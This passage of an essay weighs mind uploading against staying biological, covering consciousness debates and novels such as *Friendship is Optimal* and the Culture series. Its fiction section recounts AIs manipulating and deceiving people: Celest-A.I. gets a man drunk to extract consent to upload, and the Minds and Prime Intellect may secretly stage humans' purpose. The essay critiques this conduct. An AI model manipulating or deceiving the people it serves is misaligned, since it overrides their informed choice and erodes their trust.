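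People could also keep living experts in practice. Experts who always work beside AI may lose some of their skill, but a hospital or power company could hold regular drills without it, much as pilots practise for engine failure. These experts could keep essential services running after a breakdown, guard the means of shutting the AI down, and decide when to restore an older version, though they couldn't outthink a superintelligence. A trustworthy AI could help choose them. Shulman suggests that brain-computer interfaces might one day let the leaders of rival countries verify each other's honesty about an AI treaty, and the same technology might show whether one of these experts had taken a bribe.

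Uploads should get credit only for fixing failures that these measures would miss. If the other measures would fix two of the three failures that uploads fix in the illustration, uploads would rescue one future in 1,000. They could then cause a comparable disaster in at most one of the 950 futures where the AI works without doing more harm than good. Nobody can currently measure the danger from an enhanced human mind that precisely, so it makes sense to fund the other measures first.

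## Philosophical argument: experiences that only a digital mind could have

Uploads kept as insurance would mainly serve other people, but someone might want to upload for the experience itself, such as slowing down to watch a forest grow, or spending one afternoon in ten cities and remembering them all. If a biological brain can't have such experiences even with a superintelligence's help, uploading keeps a purpose that AI can't take over.

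### Which experiences need a digital mind

A biological human with very advanced technology could probably have a good part of what people hope for from digital life.

| Experience | What a biological human might have | What needs a digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Changing speed | Slow-motion and time-lapse films | Thinking and acting at a very different pace |
| Pausing | Anaesthesia, or suspended animation if someone invents it | Stopping mid-thought and restarting at will |
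| Branching and merging | Remote-controlled bodies, one at a time | Living the same day several times over |
| Sharing memories | Sensations passed between linked brains | Exact transfer between copies of one person |
| Editing moods and drives | Drugs, implants and gene therapy | Exact changes that the person can undo |
| New senses | Devices that send signals to the skin or brain | Perhaps nothing |
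| Simulated bodies | Headsets and brain implants | Perhaps nothing |

A faithful upload's thoughts would feel normal to it at any speed, but the outside world would seem to slow down or speed up. At a thousand times human speed, a glass falling from a table one metre high would seem to take seven and a half minutes to land. At a thousandth of human speed, a year would seem to pass in under nine hours, and an oak would seem to grow for a century in five weeks. A biological human could watch a slowed-down or sped-up film of these events, but couldn't spend seven minutes thinking about how to catch the glass as it fell.

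An upload wouldn't feel a pause. If it were paused mid-sentence for a century, it would finish the sentence when it resumed and then learn how much time had passed.

Software is easy to copy, but nobody knows how to merge two copies of a mind after they have had different experiences. Suppose an upload called Ana makes two copies of herself for a day. A dog bites one copy, and a synapse involved in her fear of dogs rises in strength from 0.2 to 0.6. The other copy spends the day with a friendly dog, and the same synapse falls to 0.1. The average, 0.35, matches what neither copy learned, and averaging trillions of synapses could ruin both memories. A superintelligence might find a way to add one copy's memories to the other's brain. Ana would then remember two versions of the same day, though nobody would have experienced both at once.

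Living brains may already share some experiences. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalamuses, which relay sensory signals. Their family reports that each can sense some of what the other sees and tastes. When Krista ate ketchup, which Tatiana dislikes, Tatiana reportedly tried to wipe it off her own tongue. Researchers have published few controlled tests, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. It suggests that two people can share sensations without becoming digital, and still have different tastes and personalities.

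The evidence on new senses is better. In 1969 the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues connected a camera to 400 vibrating points on the back of a dentist's chair. Blind people learned to recognize objects with it, and with practice they perceived the objects as in front of them rather than as patterns on their skin. In a German study from 2005, four people spent six weeks wearing a belt that always vibrated on the side facing north, and some came to feel directly where distant places lay. It is unclear whether this felt like a new sense or an unusual use of touch. An upload could have extra simulated cortex for a new sense, but a superintelligence might grow extra living cortex for a biological human.

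An upload may need a simulated body, whereas a biological human who dislikes one can take off the headset. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, some researchers worry that a brain emulation would lose learned abilities in an unfamiliar body, while others expect it to adapt if it can still learn.

### Bostrom's case for experiences beyond the human range

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that some lives far outside the human range would be very good. He calls a being posthuman if its health, cognition or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. He imagines someone who has just turned 170, has invented new art forms, and shares with friends feelings that ordinary humans can't have.

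He argues that people who have a great deal of some ability tend to want more of it. A gifted musician usually works harder at music than someone with no ear for it, and can better judge what musical ability is worth. It would be odd if further gains stopped being valuable exactly where the human range ends. He also points out that young children can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love. Adults may likewise be unable to understand why anyone would value emotions that no human brain can produce.

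Bostrom then describes a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and a sea stretching to the horizon. The sage could reasonably suppose that so much land contains something valuable, and Bostrom thinks the same about the enormous range of possible minds.

These arguments make it plausible that people are missing some kinds of experience. They are weaker as a case for uploading, because Bostrom's posthumans could be biological. A new emotion, for example, might require only some new neurons. People could explore most of these experiences without uploading, and nobody knows whether the ones that only software could have are any better. Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist at MIT, asked in the McGovern Institute article what would give a virtual life satisfaction or purpose, and how it would escape virtual versions of suffering and death.

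*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives more specific reasons to expect digital minds to have better experiences. Evolution made pain more intense than pleasure because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few seconds in a fire, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Boredom and tolerance also reduce pleasure over time. Engineers could design a digital mind without these limits, so that its best moments were as good as the worst torture is bad. A fast mind could also fit thousands of years of such experience into one calendar year.

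Shulman and Bostrom think advanced technology could also greatly improve the balance of pleasure and pain in biological humans, though it might cost more than designing a new mind. They focus mostly on "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that they confuse how much one digital mind can gain with how many digital minds there could be.

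The difference matters to anyone thinking of uploading, since only the first kind of gain would be theirs. A person who wants as much happiness in the world as possible should probably favour building new digital minds designed to be happy. Uploads would be a poor substitute because they would start with a human tendency to get bored and worry. Biological humans also wouldn't have to upload to live well alongside digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans could do extremely well with 0.01% of a vastly richer civilization's resources.

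### Whether the person who uploads would benefit

Even if posthuman life is wonderful, a person who became posthuman might not survive the change to enjoy it. Bostrom imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his. If a machine gradually turned Bloggs into Haydn, it would erase his memories, goals and personality, so Bloggs would no longer exist to enjoy the music.

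Bostrom thinks people are most likely to survive a transformation if it adds abilities without removing old ones, happens gradually, and they freely consent to every step. It also helps if they can still use their old abilities, keep their memories and many of their basic desires, stay close to the people they know, and see the change as part of their own life story. He doesn't think all these conditions are essential, and he would judge such a change no more strictly than migration, a new career or a religious conversion.

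By these standards, pausing for a night or slowing down for an afternoon is harmless, if the person survived uploading. Long periods at high speed would be harder on relationships. If an upload ran at a thousand times human speed while his biological wife went away for the weekend, he would wait about five and a half years for her to come back. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman could be bad for someone if it meant breaking their most important commitments.

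In the stranger case of branching, one copy of Ana goes to Kyoto while the other stays home to do the taxes, and they never merge. The copy at home gets nothing from the trip. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. In *The Singularity*, a reply to critics of his earlier work, Chalmers suspects there may be no deep fact about who survives as whom. He thinks this might mean nobody has a special reason to care about their own future self, though he finds it impossible to stop caring. Someone who took that view seriously might be content for one of her copies to see Kyoto.

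Editing an upload's drives carries the greatest risk of producing a successor. An upload who removed her longing for absent friends would suffer less, but she might also stop visiting them. She could save a copy of herself before the edit and return to it if the change went badly. But the restored copy would not remember the edited life, so undoing the edit would also erase whatever was good about it.

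### Whether an upload would have experiences at all

None of this is worth anything to the uploaded person if uploads are unconscious. An upload could talk about the beauty of a slow sunset without experiencing anything.

The best-known argument that uploads would be conscious comes from Chalmers, and it uses the same gradual replacement as his argument about identity. Because each artificial part does exactly what the old one did, the person behaves the same throughout. Their consciousness must then do one of three things:

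- It could vanish suddenly, but then the loss of one tiny part would turn a fully conscious person into an unconscious one.
- It could fade, but then someone who saw only in grey would sincerely insist that sunsets were as red as ever.
- It could stay, which Chalmers finds by far the most plausible.

If it stays, a fully artificial brain is conscious, and what matters is how the parts are organized, whatever they are made of.

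The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) rejects the starting point, arguing in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* that there is no such thing as a perfect functional duplicate in a different material. Artificial neurons would differ at least slightly from real ones, perhaps by an occasional millisecond in timing. Chalmers replies that real neurons are noisy, so a duplicate only has to stay within their normal variation. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change each time they fire, so small differences build up. He suspects that experience depends partly on electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain. In flies, for example, rhythms of 20 to 30 cycles per second seem to follow whatever object the fly is attending to.

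This is a good objection to treating the replacement argument as proof. It doesn't show that uploads would be unconscious, and Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that a computer might still reproduce everything important.

Integrated information theory more firmly rejects the idea that a simulated brain would be conscious. The theory equates consciousness with a system's power to shape its own past and future states as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately, and measures this power with a number called Φ (phi). In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi, who created the theory, and Christof Koch argue that even a perfectly detailed brain simulation would lack experience, just as a simulated star doesn't bend the space around the computer. In their view, consciousness depends on the physical machine, and they suspect that an ordinary computer would count as many tiny systems with very low Φ, whatever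 program it ran.

The theory also applies to merging minds. Among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest Φ counts as a mind, so two people in conversation remain two minds. In one worked example, five small circuits each score 0.19 and the network that joins them scores 0.03, so there are five tiny minds and no larger one. Two brains would become a single mind only if the links between them were strong enough for the pair to score higher than either brain alone.

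Whether an upload is conscious could depend on its hardware. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that under this theory, a silicon brain would be as conscious as we are if its physical connections were much like a natural brain's. But the theory also implies that a light sensor wired to a single bit of memory has a trace of experience, which many people find hard to believe. Tononi and Koch admit that it is currently hard even to imagine how to test some of the theory's implications directly.

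Neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive. In his January 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he connects emotions and the basic feeling of being alive to the brain's work of keeping the body going. He also disputes the replacement argument. Some neurons apparently fire to clear their own metabolic waste, so an exact silicon replacement would need a metabolism too.

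An upload could pause or slow down because only the order of an algorithm's steps matters, and a million years could pass between two of them. Seth sees this as a reason to doubt that algorithms have experiences, since living brains can't step outside physical time and conscious experience seems to flow. If he is right, uploads could change speed but would have no experiences at any speed.

He says he has no conclusive argument and that his view is in the minority. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's 2025 journal article, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* argues that the comparison with simulated stars and storms doesn't settle the question, because anyone can measure rain or gravity from outside, whereas only the subject has access to an experience. Chalmers adds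 that a simulated computer really is a computer. The dispute is over whether simulating consciousness produces the real thing, as simulating a computer does, or fails to, as simulating rain does.

Experts who study digital minds mostly favour Chalmers's side. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 specialists in fields such as philosophy, AI and forecasting. Their median estimate was a 90% chance that a computer could in principle have experiences, and they considered brain simulations the most promising kind. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who already took the idea seriously. The MIT researchers interviewed by the McGovern Institute were more divided. Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness could be possible, while Caitlin Lienkaemper doubts that any current theory is good enough to measure consciousness reliably.

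### Choosing without a reliable test

Asking the first uploads wouldn't help much. A respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) points out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would express enthusiasm by definition, while an emulation of a doubter would be uneasy. Replacing a small part of the brain first has the same problem. If the artificial part sends exactly the right signals to the rest of the brain, the person will report that nothing has changed, whether or not something has. Chalmers expects that friends and relatives with partly artificial brains would convince nearly everyone, and they probably would, but they would be just as convincing if something had changed.

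In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two possibilities. Biology might be necessary for some of the abilities that go with consciousness, in which case an upload on ordinary chips would perform worse in ways that tests could detect. Or an upload might do everything a person does and still feel nothing, in which case no test of its behaviour could reveal this.

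A rough calculation shows how good uploaded life would have to be. Suppose Ana, who is still biological and has a rejuvenated body, accepts the experts' 90% that digital minds are possible. She also guesses that there is an 80% chance that this particular machine would be conscious if any could be, and a 70% chance that the upload would be her. Her overall chance of having the experiences is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5

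Leaving aside the longer life that backups might bring, uploading is a fair bet for Ana only if life as an upload would be twice as good as her current life. She can have new senses, better moods and simulated worlds without uploading, so most of the improvement would have to come from changes of speed and from branching. Some people may want those that much, but most probably don't. Ana also loses little by waiting while the evidence improves.

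A superintelligence could greatly improve our understanding of consciousness. It could work out which brain processes accompany experience in living people and rule out theories that get those cases wrong. It might also discover that neurons do something no practical chip can copy. But in a healthy human, the right organization and living tissue always occur together, so studying humans may never show which one experience depends on. A conscious superintelligence would know from its own case that a digital mind can have experiences, but people would have to rely on its testimony. Perhaps it would find a decisive argument that nobody has thought of, but it would be unwise to upload on the assumption that it will.

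People could also choose hardware that meets more of the theories' criteria for consciousness. An artificial brain with physical connections instead of simulated ones should be conscious according to both Chalmers and integrated information theory, though perhaps not according to Seth. But its owner would lose some of the advantages of being software. To branch, she would need a second physical brain, not just a second copy of a file.

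If someone invents a scan that leaves the brain intact, Ana could stay biological while a digital copy of her lived for a century at a thousandth of her speed, and then receive the copy's memories through an implant. She would risk much less, and she would vividly remember watching the oak grow. But her memory would be just as vivid if the copy had never felt anything, so she still couldn't tell whether anyone had experienced the oak growing. If the copy was conscious, she would also have to decide what she owed it afterwards.

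## Fiction: unenhanced humans under kind AI, and societies of uploads

Nobody has yet lived as an upload or under a superintelligence, so the fullest descriptions of either life come from novelists. A novelist who writes about people free to refuse uploading has to decide where they live, what they do all day and who protects them. Those details, which a philosopher can leave out, often expose gaps in the idea. But the author also decides how everything turns out, so a character who uploads and is happy is evidence only of what the author finds plausible. We can learn more from the assumptions the author had to make to write the story.

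### The Culture

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe a civilization of thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy. Banks (1994) explains how it works in his essay *A few notes on The Culture*. The superintelligent Minds run the starships and most of the Orbitals, ring-shaped artificial worlds that can hold perhaps 50 billion people each. Machines too simple to be conscious do the factory work, and humans work only as a hobby. Humans have genetically improved bodies, with glands that release mood-changing drugs on command, and they usually live 350 to 400 years.

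Banks gives no practical reason for the Minds to keep humans, so the humans depend on the Minds' goodwill and curiosity. On a starship, humans have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Banks thinks AIs might willingly help the civilization that made them, especially if their designers encouraged it, and that they would find a universe without variety boring.

He did see that people hate to feel useless. Some people in the Culture supervise machines, and it can adjust the amount of supervision to match how much they want to do. A small organization called Contact deals with other civilizations, and its good works let everyone else feel "vicariously useful". Yudkowsky found this so unsatisfying that he made the Culture his main example of humans as minor characters. Anyone can call a referendum, and everyone affected, human or machine, has one vote. A supervising machine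 usually carries out the result.

Uploading exists in the Culture, but most people live and die in their bodies. Some have their personalities copied into an AI and, as Banks carefully puts it, die happy "feeling they continue to exist elsewhere". Others go into Storage and ask the Culture to wake them in a century, or when something interesting happens. A tourist can stay home, send out a digital version of themselves and add its memories to their own later. In the 2010 novel *Surface Detail*, a murdered woman wakes on a Culture ship because a device in her head had transmitted her mind there.

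Even so, up to a tenth of the population may be travelling through space in person at any time. Banks treats this as a long-lasting fashion. People in earlier eras spent much of their lives in virtual worlds, and people in later eras may do so again. He guesses that people who could safely upload whenever they liked would often not bother, but surveys have not yet tested this.

He also suggests that if most people chose to spend their lives drugged, the Culture would conclude that something was wrong with reality and try to improve it. By the same reasoning, a rush to upload would be a reason to ask what was wrong with biological life.

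### Reading the Culture as a dystopia

In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, an essay in The New Atlantis, Jacobs (2009) reads the Culture as liberalism on the largest possible scale, but with "dark places and puzzles". Other readers call it a dystopia. They don't simply accept its favorable view of itself, because most of the novels follow characters who belong to the Culture.

Critics find the Culture's citizens suspiciously alike. They argue that among thirty trillion people, somebody should want to raise an army of clones, yet nobody does. When the Culture needs someone ruthless, it tends to recruit an outsider. Heath (2017), in *Why the Culture Wins*, compares the Culture to the street dogs of Thailand, which all look the same within a couple of generations, whatever breeds they descend from. Critics suspect that the Minds used genetic engineering to make people easy to govern.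 The changes Banks lists affect health, senses, pleasure and intelligence, but he also jokes that his humans seem to have no real greed, fanaticism or bigotry, and he never explains how they lost these traits.

Critics also suspect that the Minds stage the humans' usefulness. A Mind could send a robot on any mission it gives a human agent, and the robot would probably do better. Banks comes close to admitting this when he says the amount of supervision can be adjusted to satisfy demand. If people know about the arrangement, it is an artificial purpose of the kind Bostrom defends, but if they don't, the Minds are deceiving them.

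A third complaint is about death. People in the Culture can choose biological immortality, but it is bad manners to pretend that death is unnatural. The Culture has no laws, only manners, which people enforce by not inviting offenders to parties. Someone who wanted to live for 10,000 years might find that pressure hard to bear. In *An interview with David Conyers, from Albedo One Magazine* (2010), the novelist Greg Egan takes a very different attitude. He thinks backup copies of a mind would simply let people carry on with fewer unwelcome interruptions. He compares people with backups to someone who has moved away from a country full of violence and disease, and who would laugh if asked whether they missed their human frailty.

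Defenders of the Culture reply that people should want the most capable minds to make the hardest decisions, just as someone playing chess for their life would be foolish to overrule the engine. That is a good argument for letting Minds fight wars, but a weaker one for letting them shape people's characters, because what counts as success there is less clear than in chess.

Whether the Minds manipulate people can't be settled, because Banks's novels leave the question open and there are no facts beyond what he wrote. The dispute still shows that a contented citizen would have trouble telling whether the Minds were serving people well or skilfully managing them. Moving into a computer run by a Mind would make the difference even harder to detect.

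### *Diaspora* and the people who stay flesh

Egan's 1997 novel *Diaspora* begins in 2975, centuries after most of humanity became software. According to Kirkus Reviews, most people live in underground computer cities, which the novel calls polises, and there are two tiny minorities, gleisners and fleshers. Gleisners have robot bodies and insist on dealing with the physical world in real time, and many have left the solar system in starships. Fleshers still have biological bodies.

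The fleshers have stayed biological, but they have divided too, and not all of them are still recognizably human. Yee (2000), in *Diaspora*, distinguishes "statics", who stay close to the ancestral human form, from "exuberants", who have used biotechnology to change themselves, sometimes drastically. Hachette India's *Diaspora* page mentions some who live in the sea or the air and others who have become "dream apes". In the novel, the dream apes' ancestors gave up language, and people called bridgers alter themselves in small steps so that very different fleshers can still communicate.

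The citizens of the polises can copy themselves, live in invented worlds and change how they think. Many are not strictly uploads. The main character, Yatima, never had a biological body and grew from a randomly mutated digital seed. Some polises encourage their citizens to ignore the physical universe, while others try to stay in touch with it.

In Egan's own synopsis, Yatima and a friend borrow an abandoned robot body and visit a thriving community in Atlanta of fleshers, the people who refuse to change. Twenty-one years later, astronomers learn that two neutron stars are about to collide, seven million years early, and bathe the Earth in gamma rays. Yatima and the friend return to warn the fleshers, but many don't believe them. Some lives are saved, but the gamma rays ravage the Earth.

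A commenter in *Diaspora by Greg Egan* (2018) notes that the fleshers have no general objection to technology but oppose uploading on principle. They had reason to be suspicious when they were told to upload or die, because the people warning them were software and the fleshers would wonder what their messengers stood to gain.

The disaster is a strong argument for uploading only because Egan's solar system has no aligned superintelligence. A superintelligence could have dug shelters, stored food and given the fleshers a warning from someone they trusted. The polises are also safer partly because their computers are underground, where people with bodies can live too. Being software doesn't keep the citizens safe for long either. They send a thousand polises into space to find out why the stars collided early, and learn that a greater danger is coming, which they can escape only by leaving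 the visible universe.

### *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*

Roger Williams wrote the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in the mid-1990s and published it in 2002. A programmer called Lawrence builds an AI that follows Isaac Asimov's Three Laws, which require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. The AI suddenly gains the power to rearrange matter and moves humanity into a simulated world where nobody can come to harm, according to the novel's TV Tropes page. Caroline, who had been dying of cancer, resents being saved.

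In notes on his website, Williams blames the misery in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* on the loss of growth. He is not at all convinced that people will find fulfilment in greater intelligence, because he thinks pleasure comes from being changed by what one does. He had seen casino players who could count cards without thinking find the game joyless, even while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. He thinks anyone who lives forever will eventually run out of room to grow and must sometimes shrink again, perhaps by gradually forgetting.

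Blackjack is a poor model for everything people might do, because a player can master it completely, while nobody has come close to exhausting mathematics or friendship. But if Williams is right, biological humans have an advantage because they already forget. An enhanced upload with a perfect memory might have to give up some of that memory to keep enjoying life.

At the end of the novel, Lawrence and Caroline are in an empty world, apparently mortal again, and find each day worth working for. Williams suggests another reading, in which they are still inside the machine and Prime Intellect has restored their sense of purpose by giving them the hardship they needed and deceiving them about its source. A reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten objected to the ending, arguing that an AI that discovers its mistake should refuse harmful requests and try to undo the damage instead of destroying itself.

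### *Friendship is Optimal*

In *Friendship is Optimal*, a 2012 story by Iceman, an AI called Celest-A.I. runs an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Her single goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". According to the wiki TV Tropes, she invents uploading and sets out to persuade everyone to become a digital pony.

Her programmer required her to get each person's consent, so she may not force anyone to upload, but she can arrange events so that they will want to. Consent also doesn't have to be informed or sober. She gets a businessman called Lars drunk before asking him, and to persuade a lonely student called David, she tells him why women reject him. After uploading, Lars spends a miserable month before asking her to change his brain so that he enjoys being a pony. When he asks why she didn't lead him to that decision sooner, she stares at him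 until he realizes that she arranged it all.

The last man on Earth keeps refusing to upload, and the AI lets him die a human before taking the planet apart to build more computers. Refusing becomes a poor option long before then, because so many people have uploaded that civilization is collapsing. TV Tropes describes a sequel by another writer, *Always Say No*, about a former soldier living in what remains. A rule that protects people's right to refuse does little for them if it doesn't also protect the world they would stay in.

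Gwern, in *MLP*, reports that readers split about evenly over whether the story is a utopia or a horrifying dystopia, and that a typical reader thought it would be hell but still better than the present world. A commenter in *a tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super agi* calls it a utopia because they would choose it over the world as it is. But an AI able to do all this could also cure the sick and help the lonely in their own bodies, which makes the uploading look much less generous. Celest-A.I. needs people to upload because it lets her satisfy their values more completely by her own measure.

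### *The Gentle Romance*

Nobody pressures the main character to upload in *The Gentle Romance*, a January 2025 story by Ngo, a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind.

He is a lonely programmer who starts with an AI assistant in his glasses. He then gets a "meta-self", an AI that learns from his behaviour to predict what he would think after longer reflection. Its predictions are good, but some of its phrasing makes him suspect an alien mind underneath, so he buys a scanner that reads his brain directly. Later he runs copies of parts of his mind on remote computers, and gets an implant that adds their memories to his own. Eventually his brain is a small, slow part of a much larger mind. He and his wife, Elena, let their bodies die in a hospital, and he barely notices the change.

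They then merge into one person, who raises three digital children and joins a group mind. The group later separates for a while so that each member can decide alone whether to leave for the stars.

Ngo makes this gentle by assuming a headset that can record individual neurons throughout a living brain, which no existing instrument comes close to doing. The process also differs from the one Chalmers defends, which involves gradually replacing neurons with exact equivalents. The man in the story adds new parts outside his head until he relies on them, then discards the brain. Some readers think he and Elena died in the hospital. Others find the story hopeful, because he has time to think before each step and could have stopped at any of them.

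He overcomes his original problem, loneliness, while he is still biological. The assistant helps him understand his fears, and he makes friends at a book club, where he meets Elena. Uploading later gives them a closeness that two separate brains couldn't have.

### Comparing the stories

| Story | Who decides | Who understands most | Can people refuse to upload? | Does uploading solve the problem? |
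|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Culture | Mostly the Minds, despite the votes | The Minds | Yes, and most do | No, an ordinary upload is just as unnecessary |
| *Diaspora* | Each community for itself | The software citizens | Yes, but many who do are killed | It saves people from one disaster |
| *Prime Intellect* | The AI, within its laws | The AI, though it misjudges people | No | No, everyone already lives in the machine |
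| *Friendship is Optimal* | The AI | The AI | Formally | Yes, but the AI could have helped in other ways |
| *The Gentle Romance* | Individuals, then groups | The digital children | Yes | His loneliness ends before he uploads |

People who become software keep control of their lives only in *Diaspora* and *The Gentle Romance*, and neither story has a superintelligence in charge. The AIs in Ngo's *The Gentle Romance* understand people very well, but they have almost disappeared from the plot by the end, and Ngo doesn't explain why they never took over the decisions. In the two stories where an AI runs the computers, uploaded people have less power than anyone in the Culture.

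The stories make a better case for uploading as a way to understand more. Ngo's digital children play in four-dimensional worlds, and theorems that the best human mathematicians struggled with are obvious to them. Their parent, who is also digital by then, can't follow them into their stranger worlds. Starting out human still matters after uploading, at least for someone who wants to stay recognizable.

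In *Diaspora*, a former flesher who has uploaded solves this more cleverly by making a chain of copies of himself, each slightly different from the one before, until the last copy can communicate with an alien. Each copy has to understand only its neighbours. Conitzer's ants could have used such a chain, although a message might lose much of its meaning, and the ant receiving it would still hear only what an ant can grasp. An aligned superintelligence could also build the intermediate minds from scratch, so the person asking the question wouldn't have to upload.

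Refusing to upload is safest when the AI doesn't need people to agree. The Minds gain nothing when a citizen uploads, so they have no reason to press anyone, whereas Celest-A.I. can't fully achieve her goal until everyone agrees. But even without pressure, people may drift towards uploading. In Ngo's story, billions stay in their bodies or remain separate uploads, but more and more of them join group minds over time. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 427*, describes another writer's optimistic forecast, in which humanity deliberately divides itself once uploading is possible and offers people the choice of merging with machines. In separate societies, people who refuse would live among others who had made the same choice, in a world that still worked without those who left.
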